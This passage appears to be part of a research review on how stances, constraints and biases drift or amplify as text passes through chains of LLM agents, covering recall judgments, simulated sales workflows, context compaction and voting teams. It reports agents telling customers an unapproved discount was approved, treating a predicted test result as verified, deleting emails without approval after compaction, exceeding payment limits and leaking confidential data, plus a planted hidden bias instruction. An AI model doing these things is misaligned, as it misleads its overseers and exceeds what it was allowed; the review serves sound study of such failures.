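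The shift did not grow with each hop, because the later agents moved back toward the judgment they gave when they saw only the official evidence. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring. For example, an agent that would be mildly against recall on the evidence alone, and receives a verdict mildly in favour, might answer that it is neutral or return to being mildly against. By contrast, Alexander supposes that in Claude's conversations with itself, each hop adds a little to the shift.

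The inherited stance differed from the receiver's own in 366 of the 576 handoffs. In these cases, the receiver kept the inherited stance 58% of the time and gave exactly its own 22% of the time. On average, it moved about a quarter of the way from the inherited stance to its own. Many of these disagreements arose because different models often judge the same case differently, not because of the comments.

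In Hsu and colleagues' data, receivers made bigger corrections to more distant stances but left more of the difference in place. The average correction was 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart, or 38% of the gap, and 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart, or at most 22% of the gap. Hsu and colleagues write that receivers discount a stance in proportion to its distance from their own, which seems stronger than their figures support.

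The instructions encouraged re-anchoring by presenting the earlier judgment as "for reference only" and telling each agent to form its own from the evidence. Agents that have to carry out a predecessor's decision, like those in Sun and colleagues' study, might not move back at all.

Models corrected copies of themselves less than they corrected other models. They kept an inherited stance in 76% of disagreements when the sender was a copy, compared with 53% when it was a different model, even though the distances were similar. Single-model chains also retained more of the shift at later positions (0.116 compared with 0.079), but that difference could be due to chance.

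### Why reasons carry more than verdicts

To find out which parts of the message influenced the later agents, the researchers removed parts of it. With the full message, the later agents' stances ended up 0.097 above their stances based on the evidence alone. This gap fell to 0.021 when the message included the stance and confidence but no reason, and to 0.067 when it included the reason but no numbers.

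A plausible explanation is that a bare number gives the receiver nothing to weigh against pages of evidence, while a reason presents selected facts in a certain light and so can affect how the receiver reads the rest. But the reason may also just state the verdict in words, such as "he should be recalled". Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effects of argument, tone and a verdict expressed in words.

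The arguments in the comments seem to have mattered little. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, and the agents that repeated none still shifted by 0.147, though their reasons became more negative in tone. A reviewer who searched the messages for claims taken from the comments would miss most of the influence. Ten comments chosen to be more extreme produced roughly twice the shift of ten mild ones, but showing the agent 50 or 100 comments did not increase it.

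### A return to the evidence or to a habit

In another version of the experiment, all three agents could read the slanted comments. The later agents then shifted 0.032 further toward the slant than when only the first agent had seen them.

Even when the later agents could see the comments, their total shift was surprisingly small. They shifted by 0.091 on average without the comments and by about 0.12 with them. The first agent, which saw the same comments but no earlier verdict, shifted by 0.171. If each later agent averaged the verdict it received with its own reading of its prompt, it should also have shifted by about 0.171, because both the verdict and its own reading would have moved by that much. Something else must have reduced the shift. The comments may have had less effect in a longer prompt, or the agents may have drifted toward a stance they usually take.

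Hsu and colleagues warn that they have not ruled out the second possibility, a return to the model's usual stance. They compared each receiver's answer with its evidence-only judgment of the same case, but not with its average stance over all the cases. Without the comments, all three models leaned against recall on average, by 0.36 for GPT-4.1, 0.11 for Claude and 0.06 for Gemini. After comments in favour of recall, a return to this average would look much the same as a return to the evidence. The comments against recall don't settle the matter either, because they pushed the stance below the models' average, and a return to that average would also raise it.

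The two explanations make opposite predictions in some cases. Suppose a model usually answers −1 on the original scale from −3 to 3, but the evidence about one official leads it to answer 1. If it then receives a verdict of 0, it should move up if it re-anchors on the evidence and down if it returns to its habit. The existing data may contain enough such cases to check.

If agents return to the evidence, the extra hops in a longer chain should gradually remove an outside influence. But the agents may instead be returning to a habit. In that case the habit is an attractor, and returning to it looked like resistance to manipulation only because the comments had pushed the agents away from it. Three agents are too few to show where the stance would settle. Evidence and habit may also both influence the agents at once, a case covered in the section on agent organizations.

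### Conditions that keep a relay faithful

Zeng concludes that a relay collapses only if its agents have to transform the content or if the model is weak. The claim about transformation rests on a comparison with Ao and colleagues, who used a different model, task and measure. Experiments that changed only the instruction give stronger evidence that what agents are told to do matters. Examples are Zeng's comparison of two kinds of prose and Perez and colleagues' series of requested changes, from very minor to radical. An extra task does not seem to hurt a strong model's accuracy as long as the agent still has to pass everything on, since Zeng's agents with an extra task were as accurate as those without one.

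A stronger model helps most when the message already contains what the next agent needs. It copies facts almost perfectly, but it cannot pass on a rule it has not discovered. In Liu's games, the two strongest models lost almost nothing in games whose rules they could work out within two rounds. They lost most in games that took them longer, many of which the weaker models could not learn. Better models may therefore shift the losses to harder tasks instead of ending them.

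Access to the source has the clearest support, because Liu changed only what the writer of a note could read. The results of Hsu and colleagues fit this pattern but do not test it, since every agent in their chains had the official evidence. Removing that evidence from the later agents would show whether it pulled them back. A source can also keep a bias going, as in their other result, so rereading sources helps a relay only if the sources are more reliable than the messages.

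None of these experiments combines a strict instruction to preserve a message with content on which the model has a known leaning. The models had little basis for preferring any of Zeng's names or Liu's made-up words, and Hsu and colleagues asked for a new judgment at every hop. A direct test would tell a chain of agents to pass on two recommendations unchanged, one that a strong model tends to soften when it writes freely and one that it tends to strengthen, and compare the results.

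## Simulated company workflows and agents on open platforms

Besides relaying messages, agents in a company would fill in forms, merge documents that disagree and decide what a customer gets to see. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated five kinds of company work to find cases in which a team of agents breaks a rule even though each agent's step looks reasonable. In one simulation, the agents have to relay a tentative opinion, the kind of content that disappeared fastest from the library article in *Lost Before Translation*.

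### A discount that nobody has approved

A customer wants 18% off a contract renewal. At a meeting, a finance manager looks at the numbers and is personally inclined to support the discount. Only the pricing committee can approve it, and the committee was not at the meeting and does not know about the request. Six agents then handle the deal:

- A deal agent summarizes the transcript of the meeting.
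- A second agent enters the deal in the customer database.
- A third updates the sales forecast.
- A fourth drafts an email to the customer.
- A sales representative sends the email, edits it or holds it back.
- A finance reviewer answers for the committee, but only if someone asks.

Only the deal agent sees the transcript. In each run, the agents go through the workflow twice. Ma and colleagues did three runs with each of ten models under each of five conditions, 150 in total. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each document and had to back every judgment with a quotation. The table gives the share of documents that were wrong on three points.

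| Document | How tentative the support was | Whether the discount was approved | What the request covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Database record | 55% | 29% | 3% |
| Forecast | 54% | 25% | 1% |
| Email draft | 37% | 22% | 2% |
| Email as sent | 36% | 25% | 3% |
| Second summary | 61% | 40% | 2% |

In 137 of 146 first summaries, the deal agent left out the manager's doubt, but only three of those summaries were wrong about the approval. The typical first summary therefore made the manager's inclination look firmer than it was, without claiming that anyone had approved the discount. The content of the request hardly changed at any stage.

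Later documents misstated the manager's doubt less often than the first summary did, which is odd because their writers never saw the transcript. The judging model may have counted a phrase like "pending approval" as tentative enough, even when the manager's own doubt was gone. The 146 summaries describe nearly the same meeting, so they are strong evidence about this transcript but much weaker evidence about hedges in general.

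Errors about the approval rose from 2% in the first summary to 40% in the second, but some of the later errors may be failures to notice a real approval rather than drift toward approval. The finance reviewer became involved in 71% of the runs. If the reviewer then approved the discount, the true status changed, and the judging model scored later documents against the new status. In one run with Kimi K2.5, the reviewer confirmed the discount, but a later summary still claimed that the committee "has not yet been engaged", and the agent handling the account asked for approval again.

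### How the false approval arose

Ma and colleagues traced one false approval through five hops:

1. The first summary left out the manager's hedge.
2. The database record gave the request a review status, although nobody had submitted it for review.
3. The next document still listed approval as a requirement.
4. So did the one after it.
5. The final email presented the discount to the customer as approved.

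The agent that sent this email had earlier recognized that the approval was missing. The correct status survived until the fourth document and the last step reversed it, so the false claim did not develop gradually.

Problems often arose when agents merged documents. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a database record with a summary that contradicted it. The agent never pointed out the contradiction, and it chose the version that committed the company further in 41 runs and the more cautious version in nine.

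This looks like a bias toward commitment, but an agent that simply trusted official records over summaries would have made much the same choices. The first database record was wrong about the approval far more often than the first summary, so the database was probably the more committal document in most of these conflicts. Runs in which the database is the more cautious document would distinguish the two explanations.

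The database form may contribute as much as the models to errors about the approval. Its status field has four options, none of which means that one manager likes the idea and nobody has asked the committee, and its notes field holds only 200 characters. Errors about the approval first appeared in this record in 41 runs, more often than in any other document. A form like this can reduce very different messages to the same few states. A person filling it in would face the same problem, so these errors need not reflect any disposition of the models.

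Another simulation had a similar flaw. One agent reviewed a contract, and a second summarized the review for a third, which approved purchases. The summary template had no field for the reviewer's identity, and that information reached the approving agent in only 9 of 240 runs.

### Errors that another agent caught

The discount's status drifted at some point in 96 of the 150 runs. In 60 of these, an agent caught an error before it reached the customer, usually when the sales representative decided whether to send the email (35 runs) or when another agent drafted it (16 runs). In 38 runs, the customer still received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. (The two figures add up to 98, so they do not divide the 96 runs neatly into caught and missed errors.)

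In a third of all runs, agents sent no email. Holding an email back protects the customer, but it leaves any false entry uncorrected in the database for the next agent to read. It also makes the overall error rate look better. Ma and colleagues report that 25% of runs ended in a false email, but 38% of the 100 emails sent were false.

Still, agents in the workflow caught far more errors than those in Zeng's relay, where a planted false name went unnoticed because nothing contradicted it. In the workflow, an agent sometimes had two documents that disagreed, and the sales representative's job was to decide whether the email should go out. Agents that only pass on an answer seem to catch much less. In another simulation, a specialist gave an assistant confidential information that the employee who had asked was not entitled to know, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of 73 cases.

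### Time pressure, forms and merge rules

Each of the five conditions had 30 runs. In the baseline, the financial quarter ended in 18 days, which put pressure on the agents to close the deal.

| Condition | Emails sent | False emails | Share of sent emails that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| No time pressure | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Prefer the less committal version when documents disagree | 21 | 5 | 24% |
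| Automatic question to the finance reviewer | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Four more fields in the database | 25 | 12 | 48% |

Removing the time pressure and changing the merge rule each cut the number of false emails from nine to five. Without time pressure, agents sent far fewer emails, but those they sent were false almost as often as before. With the new merge rule, they sent as many emails as in the baseline, but fewer were false. That makes the rule the more promising remedy, although chance could easily produce a difference of four runs in thirty.

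The automatic question brought in the reviewer in 29 of 30 runs, but seven emails were still false. An answer that arrives mid-workflow does not change documents agents have already written.

Surprisingly, the richer database form, which had room for details about the approver, did worst, and agents using it consulted the reviewer least. Ma and colleagues suggest that later agents may take a completed field as proof that someone has done the review. Fixed headings helped Zeng's weak model keep facts, but they may also make a false entry more convincing.

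All ten models produced a false email at least once, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 9 of its 15 runs and Grok 4.3 in only one. Ma and colleagues later strengthened the sales representative's final check, but 3 of 20 new runs still ended in a false email. They ran this test only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the original ten, so nobody knows how often that model would have failed without the stronger check.

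These runs don't show an attractor, because they all began with an unapproved discount. A proper test would start some runs with a discount the committee had approved and others with one it had rejected. If approved discounts kept their status while unapproved and rejected ones became approved, the workflow would have an attractor at approval. If mistakes were equally common in every direction, agents would just be losing track of the status, as one did in the run with Kimi K2.5.

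### Totals that grow without any drift

A team of agents can also go wrong without any message changing. In a fourth simulation, one customer complained to five service agents in turn, including support, billing and retention. Each agent could pay up to $20 in compensation without asking anyone, but company policy set a limit of $40 per customer per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents' combined payments exceeded this limit, even though each agent was entitled to make its own payment.

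In 69% of the runs that exceeded the limit, the agent whose payment crossed it already had the earlier total in its context, so the problem was not a failure to pass on information. Few of the agents had looked up the policy, and paying helped them meet their targets. Stronger pressure to meet those targets raised the average total from $63 to $72. The excess accumulated over similar decisions, so an analysis of message drift would have missed it.

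### A predicted result becomes a test result

Ma and colleagues also had an AI auditor read 100 existing records of agent teams working on benchmark tasks such as programming and mathematics. The auditor reported problems in 29 of them. Often, one agent had treated as established fact something the previous agent was unsure about.

In one record, an agent reported that it could not yet run a test because a library was missing, but it included the output it expected. After a single handoff, the planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the software fix verified.

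These records are useful because Ma and colleagues did not design the tasks to produce such errors. But the records cannot show whether agents more often remove uncertainty or add it. The auditor was looking for failures, so it would probably not have reported an agent that presented an established fact as uncertain. About half of the records come from GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the discount runs.

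### Do later agents remove errors?

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about errors in agent teams. Two or three agents took turns answering questions on topics like DNA and the Roman Empire, and a program scored each answer for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

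The main experiment cannot support the claim that passing an answer along reduces errors. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for all first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for all third agents just as closely, so the models evidently always ran in the same order. The score may have fallen simply because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, regardless of what it reads first.

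In a smaller comparison of six agent orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, lower than GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so revising earlier answers may have some benefit. But every agent also saw the original question and all the previous answers, so the experiment tests revision with access to the source and provides little evidence about relays.

Jamshidi and colleagues also found that answers with more semantic drift, or departure from the question and its facts, contained more unsupported claims. They call drift a major driver of these errors, but they only observed that the two occur together. Difficult topics might cause both. The error score also partly measures how closely an answer resembles a list of reference facts, so an answer that strays from the topic will tend to score badly on both measures. The correlation could justify checking answers that drift. To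 show that drift causes errors, the researchers would have to vary the drift while keeping the question and the models the same.

### Agents on social networks

Chirper.ai and Moltbook are social networks for AI agents. People create the agents and give them instructions, and the agents post and reply to one another in public. Unlike the experiments, these platforms have large numbers of agents that interact for months without a researcher choosing their messages. If their posts grew more alike over time, that could suggest, but would not prove, that the agents had drifted toward an attractor.

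The same trend could appear even if no agent influenced another. Suppose model A writes posts with an average positivity of 0.8 and model B writes posts with an average of 0.2. If A's share of the accounts grows from 50% to 90%, the platform's average rises from 0.5 to 0.74 and its posts become more uniform, although neither model has changed. Agents built on the same model would also sound alike from their first post, before they had read anything.

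The agents' instructions are another possible cause. If many owners copy a popular persona, their agents will share its interests and vocabulary. A person may also have dictated or written a post, and an outside observer usually cannot tell. Agents may also post about the same topic because they are reacting to the same news.

Looking at replies instead of overall trends does not solve the problem. Suppose a study found that agents often answer toxic posts with toxic comments. The posts might have provoked the comments, but agents with aggressive instructions might also seek out hostile threads, or the platform might show them more such threads. Comparing each agent with its own earlier behaviour would remove stable differences between agents, but not the effect of an owner changing the instructions or the model.

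These platforms are also structured very differently from a chain. An agent may read dozens of posts before it writes one, and votes or rankings may determine which posts it reads. Popular posts can spread because agents see them more often, even if no agent's rewriting favours their style. To isolate the effect of reading other agents' posts, a platform could randomly assign some new agents to a feed that excludes those posts and give them the same models and instructions as the rest.

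### What records from a real relay would have to include

No published study appears to have measured drift toward an attractor in a deployed relay of agents. Ma and colleagues used simulated companies, and their auditor read records from benchmark tasks. Public posts on a social network show what agents wrote, but usually not what they had read.

Ordinary logs may miss faults in how messages pass between agents, as Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) explain in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*. Software between two agents may shorten, filter or misdirect a message while every component reports success. To detect this, a company needs both the text one agent sent and the text the next agent received. Hafez and colleagues could not test for such faults because in their data a single logged message served as both.

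They also propose a measure of how much an agent's reply shapes what it receives next. Let *S* be the message an agent receives, *A* its reply and *S*′ the next message it receives. The contribution of the reply is

ε = 1 − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *A*) / *H*(*S*′ | *S*)

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the next message in bits. If someone who knows only *S* has 4 bits of uncertainty about the next message, and knowing the reply as well reduces this to 3 bits, the contribution is 0.25. When the researchers replaced the real replies with others from the same conversation, the measured contribution fell by 87–92%, so the measure does respond to the actual exchange. Their data on conversations between models consisted of only eight runs of 25 turns.

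This measure could detect that a handoff no longer has an effect, but it cannot show where the texts are drifting. It also fails in the clearest case of an attractor, when two agents settle into a perfect cycle. Each message then completely determines the next, so *H*(*S*′ | *S*) is zero and the contribution is undefined.

To look for an attractor in a real relay, researchers would need at least these records for every hop:

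- the exact text sent and the exact text received
- everything else in the receiving agent's prompt, including its instructions, files and any messages from people
- the model, its version and its settings
- the true state of the matter at that time, such as whether the committee had approved the discount

They would also need to know which earlier messages each new message drew on, because real workflows branch and merge. Even a company's complete logs would rarely contain two chains that differ only in their first message, because jobs that start differently usually also differ in their documents, deadlines and customers.

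Researchers could create such pairs by copying a sample of real handoffs into a test system, replacing each message with two versions, one from each side of the suspected attractor, and letting the agents continue from each version. If the two runs converged, the workflow would have an attractor. Repeating the test with the original source supplied at every handoff would show how much of the convergence came from relying on the relayed message.

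## Whether chains in agent organizations amplify weak dispositions

Suppose that reports on a company's project pass through ten AI agents, each of which tends to make delays sound slightly less serious. A warning that the chain will amplify this tendency could mean three different things:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation: the end of the chain shifts more than one hop does | The tenth report is rosier than the first | Scores for the same chains after one hop and at the end |
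| Overshoot: the end is more extreme than any agent's own answer | The tenth report is rosier than any of the agents would write from the engineers' notes | Each agent's direct answer from the original material |
| Collective aim: the organization pursues something that no agent wants | The agents together keep the project alive, though none of them would choose to | Behaviour that adapts to obstacles, and tests of each agent alone |

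Perez and colleagues found accumulation in most of their chains, but a chain can accumulate error without becoming more biased than its members. Suppose the project is six weeks late, and every agent would say four weeks if asked for its own view of the notes. The first agent's task is to pass the notes on, so it stays close to them and writes five and a half. Later reports drift down to four. The error has grown fourfold, from half a week to two weeks, but the last report gives the same estimate that any one agent would have given alone.

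Even the learners who turned a 60% prior into a 95% majority do not overshoot by this standard, because any one of them would pick the favoured rule every time if asked without any records.

### How much drift fits into a short chain

Perez and colleagues measured attractors over 50 hops, while a job in a company might pass through three to six agents. If a chain removes 80% of the starting differences in 50 hops, and every hop removes the same share *p* of the remaining difference, then (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.2 and *p* is about 3.2%. At that rate, three hops remove only 9% of the difference, six hops remove 18%, and removing half takes about 22 hops. An attractor that looks strong in a long experiment could therefore be hard to notice in a small team.

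In many chains, the pull probably changes from hop to hop. In ChatGPT's summaries of stories and in paraphrases of scientific findings, nearly all the change came at the first hop. With that pattern, a team of three would show most of the drift, but so would an ordinary test of one output. Such a test would miss a pull that starts weak but grows quickly enough to affect even a small team.

### Adding evidence at every hop

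Agents in an organization can often read something besides the previous message. In the recall experiment, agents that inherited a stance different from their own moved on average 24% of the way back toward what their own evidence suggested. We can add this to the calculation. Let *x* be the position of the message, with the evidence at 0 and the attractor at 1. Each hop then gives

new *x* = *x* + 0.032 (1 − *x*) − 0.24 *x*

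The message stops moving when the two pulls balance, at *x* = 0.032 / 0.272, or about 12% of the way from the evidence to the attractor. It covers about 85% of that distance in six hops, so making the chain longer hardly matters. Drift still accumulates, since a message that starts at the evidence moves 3.2% of the way to the attractor at the first hop and ends nearly four times as far from the evidence.

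This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it combines an assumed strength of text drift with a figure from political judgments, and the two pulls may be very different when they act on the same task.

The result changes if all the agents read the evidence with the same leaning. The 24% is a move toward each agent's own reading, which need not be what the evidence supports. If every agent's reading lies 30% of the way to the attractor, the chain ends at 38%. Thirty of those points come from the leaning, which a single agent would also show, and the other eight are overshoot. Rereading the evidence at every hop cannot remove the thirty points that come from the leaning. Mixing models may not remove them either, since the three models in the recall experiment came from different companies but all leaned against recall before they saw any comments.

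### Summaries of summaries

A single agent can form a long chain with itself. A language model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When a long job fills the window, compaction begins: the software prompts the model to summarize its work, deletes the rest, and lets it continue from the summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the coding agents Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all build each new summary on the one before. An agent that compacts thirty times is therefore a chain of thirty hops, although it also reads files and test results in between.

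*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what such chains lose. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing its source code. The first message contained three rules: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or base its work on the original code. On average, 0.92 of these rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the software explicitly instructed the model to keep the user's constraints.

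By these figures, the first summary lost 31% of the rules, and each later summary lost only 5–7% of the remaining rules. Some of the later increase may come from differences between models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest limit, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries.

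Compaction also lost some kinds of instructions more than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. After one compaction, the summaries had lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writes down only what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the restrictions. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, task scores hardly depended on how often they compacted, so a company that checked only the finished work could easily miss the lost rules. The losses did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

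When an instruction disappears, the agent has to use something else in its place. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual decisions into a long project conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the decisions survived, falling to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. They report that the model confidently used the usual defaults in place of the lost decisions.

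Forgetting can produce an attractor. If many projects start with different retry limits and all the limits get lost, every project ends up with three retries. The model would also choose three for a new project, so the organization has returned to its agents' ordinary habits without overshooting them.

The experiment does not quite establish such an attractor, because every decision was unusual by design. A comparison with projects that had chosen usual values, such as three retries, would show whether those values survive better. Each round compressed the conversation more (9-fold, then 17-fold, then 31-fold), so one very short summary might have lost as much as three successive ones. The researchers also had an interest in the result, since they propose a different way of storing facts.

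Losing a constraint in a single compaction can change what an agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed until the compaction, then deleted emails without approval. Extracting such constraints in a separate step before summarizing preserved more than 90% of them in three controlled scenarios.

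### Stored notes and circulating reports

Agents also store notes and read them back later, sometimes after software has merged several notes into one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. For example, "The customer may have a discount if the committee agrees" could become "The customer may have a discount". The missing limits led to unauthorized actions, which stopped when the software stored each claim with a label for its authority.

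The same survey suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss of constraints. Its evidence is that coding agents solved as many problems when software replaced old tool outputs with placeholders as when a model summarized them. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task visible to the agent, so neither could have lost the task's rules.

Text can pass through many hops even in an organization with few levels, because reports and instructions travel back and forth. Suppose that workers report to a team leader, who reports to a manager, and the manager's instructions return by the same route. That makes four hops per round and 40 hops in ten rounds. If each hop removed 3.2% of the remaining differences, the ten rounds would remove 72% of the starting differences.

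Evidence again makes a large difference. If one agent in each round of four hops rereads the evidence and moves 24% of the way toward it, the message settles between 29% and 36% of the way to the attractor. If all four do so, it settles at 12%, as before. How often agents reread the evidence may therefore matter more than how many agents there are.

### Averaging keeps a shared leaning and voting can amplify it

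An organization can have several agents do the same step and combine their answers, instead of giving each step to one agent. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) used a small Qwen model to compare three layouts on a twelve-step task. At each step, the agents had to update a number, a letter and a level by fixed rules.

| Layout | Who does each step | Total error over twelve steps |
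|---|---|---|
| Chain | One agent | 2,094 |
| Star | Four agents propose answers and a judge combines them | 1,184 |
| Mesh | Four agents criticize one another's answers and then vote | 1,241 |

Parks and Alharthi attribute the difference to random error. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size, so the chain's error should be twice as large as the others'. The observed ratios are 1.8 and 1.7, which they treat as a match. To achieve its improvement, the star needs five model calls per step instead of one. It was also the most sensitive to a changed input. Changing the number by 15 moved the star's final answer by 444 on average, compared with 238 for the chain.

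This explanation assumes that the errors average out to zero, so it does not apply to a leaning that all the agents share. In the first section's example, a steady shift of one point per hop and random errors of about five points per hop each came to about 25 points after 25 hops. If four agents write each version and software averages their scores, the random error falls to 12.5 points, but the shift is still 25.

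Voting can strengthen a shared leaning. The theory of Liu and colleagues covers organizations in which small groups vote and pass their decisions up to groups that vote again. Suppose each agent independently chooses option A 60% of the time. A majority of three agents then chooses A 65% of the time. A second level of voting raises this to 72%, a third to 80%, and a fourth, with 81 agents in total, to 90%.

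Liu and colleagues use this to study correct answers, where it is an advantage. But the calculation is the same if A is just an option that all the agents slightly prefer. The organization then chooses A much more often than any of its agents would, which is overshoot. This overshoot comes from counting votes, so no agent has to change another's mind.

Unreliable messages between levels can cancel this effect. With groups of three independent voters, the leaning fades to an even split once more than one vote in six gets flipped on the way up. The effect also disappears if the agents always vote alike, because the majority then only repeats what one agent would have said. Copies of one model may often vote alike, since a model that chooses A in 60% of cases might choose it every time in those cases and never in the others. Liu and colleagues checked their theory with synthetic simulations,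 not with language models.

### Direct tests of bias growing across agents

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested for overshoot most directly. They adapted 70 scenarios from a discrimination test by Anthropic so that agents had to decide which of three people should get priority for something, such as a visa or an organ transplant. The three people differed in age, gender and race. The first agent divided 100% among them and gave reasons. Three more copies of the same model then did the same in turn, each given the original question and all the earlier reasoning.

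The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal each division was. An equal division scores 0, and in their worked examples, a division of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.27 and one of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.40. They then divided each later agent's average score by the first agent's. Since all the agents are copies with the same question, the first agent's answer is also what any of the others would have given if asked directly.

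The divisions became more unequal along the chain for all eight models. Giving the agents different professions or functions did not prevent this, although an agent told to reflect critically on the earlier answers sometimes reduced the inequality for one step. In a more densely connected layout, repeated four times, inequality reached 2.04 times its starting level with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two.

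Hsu and colleagues' agents also had the evidence and an earlier verdict, but an outside influence shrank in their chains. The difference may come from how agents use the earlier verdict. Suppose that each agent, reading a question alone, would be 60% sure of one of two candidates, or odds of 3 to 2. If an agent averages the inherited verdict with its own reading, it stays at 60%. But if it treats the verdict as separate evidence, it multiplies the two odds and becomes 69% sure. A third agent that does the same reaches 77% and a fourth 84%, because each agent counts the same evidence again.

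In a related explanation, Li and colleagues write that later agents tend to agree with earlier ones and exaggerate their reasons. They also write that the process often starts from a small random fluctuation, which would mean that it amplifies chance rather than a disposition. Running each scenario many times would distinguish the two, because a disposition, unlike chance, should favour the same person in most runs.

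The evidence for a disposition is incomplete. The last agents in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 copies tended to favour younger people, women and Black people, but the researchers report this preference only for the end of the chain, so it may not have grown along the way. The published prompts also told the agents to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics", and an organization that forbade this might get a different result. It would also be useful to test a single agent reconsidering its own answer three times, because the later agents' confidence might come from extra reasoning and not from working with other agents.

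In another example, the researchers added a sentence associating innovation with young people to a visa case. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and later agents favoured that applicant even more. The researchers call the sentence neutral, but it gives a reason to prefer the youngest applicant, so the first agent's response is not very surprising. The increase among later agents is more relevant here, though it comes from a single example.

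### Planted bias in a prediction team

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias instead of looking for an existing one. Their agents predicted whether students would pass a mathematics course, with a hidden instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases. They scored the bias by how far the instruction shifted the predicted failure rates. For example, if predicted failures fall by 10 percentage points for women and rise by 5 for men, the score for favouring women is 0.15.

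They tried a single predicting agent, a team of two in which another agent first explained patterns in the data, and a team of three with a judge. The team of three also used a conventional statistical program. If the program and the predicting agent disagreed about a student, the judge decided. These are the scores when the instruction favoured women:

| Model | One agent | Two agents, both biased | Three agents, all biased | Sum when each of the three is biased alone |
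|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.366 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.194 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that when all the agents are biased, the team's bias exceeds the sum of the individual biases. In this table, that is true of only two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The team of three was less biased than a single biased agent for every model except GPT-5.4, where the difference is within the margin of error. The team of two was less biased than a single biased agent for three of the five models.

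Gemini's high score for the full team probably reflects a failed safeguard. If only the predicting agent is biased, the statistical program often disagrees with it, and an unbiased judge can correct the result. If the judge is biased too, this correction disappears and the agents' biases reinforce each other, but the bias does not grow from hop to hop. A hidden instruction is much stronger than a weak disposition, so the experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary leanings.

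Unsupported claims can also spread through a network. In Jamshidi (2026), *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, six agents answered factual questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' previous answers. The amplification factor for unsupported claims was 1.34, where a value above 1 means growth. It was 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. It fell to 1.08 with a defence that checked claims and reduced the influence of unreliable agents. But in the question-answering chains of *Hallucination Cascade*, later answers contained fewer unsupported claims.

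### What tests of single agents can miss

Perez and colleagues extend their warning about tests of single outputs to training. Developers train models on people's ratings of single responses, so a model can score well in both training and testing and still have an undesirable attractor. Li and colleagues' results support this concern, because their agents' direct answers were less extreme than those at the end of the chain.

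Hsu and colleagues regard a relay as a partial filter against manipulation. They acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and wrote messages to get through it. The manipulation they tested came from outside the chain, whereas a model's own disposition acts on every agent in the chain.

The two positions mostly concern different kinds of content. Perez and colleagues' models rewrote texts without access to the original, so they had nothing to correct the tone against. Hsu and colleagues' agents made a judgment and could consult the evidence. A company's agents do both kinds of work. When they pass on a sales forecast, for example, they may be able to check the figures against a database, but they usually have nothing to check the optimistic tone against. In self-play debates, too, the models' tone became warmer while their stated opinions did not regularly become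 more extreme.

### Aims that no agent has

The claim that an organization has a collective aim is the hardest to establish. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing it. The study, which mainly uses Claude models, compares single agents with teams in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. It measures how well they do the work and how closely they follow the developer's published standards of behaviour. Both measures are necessary because a system could avoid breaking any rules by doing nothing. According to the title, the organizations did better on the first measure and worse on the second.

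Such a result would show that testing agents individually can make an organization look better than it is, but not that the organization has an aim. Dividing up the work can produce bad outcomes without one. An agent that writes one part of a plan may not know what the other parts are for, and would object if it saw the whole. The five service agents that together paid a customer too much compensation were not necessarily trying as a group to overspend.

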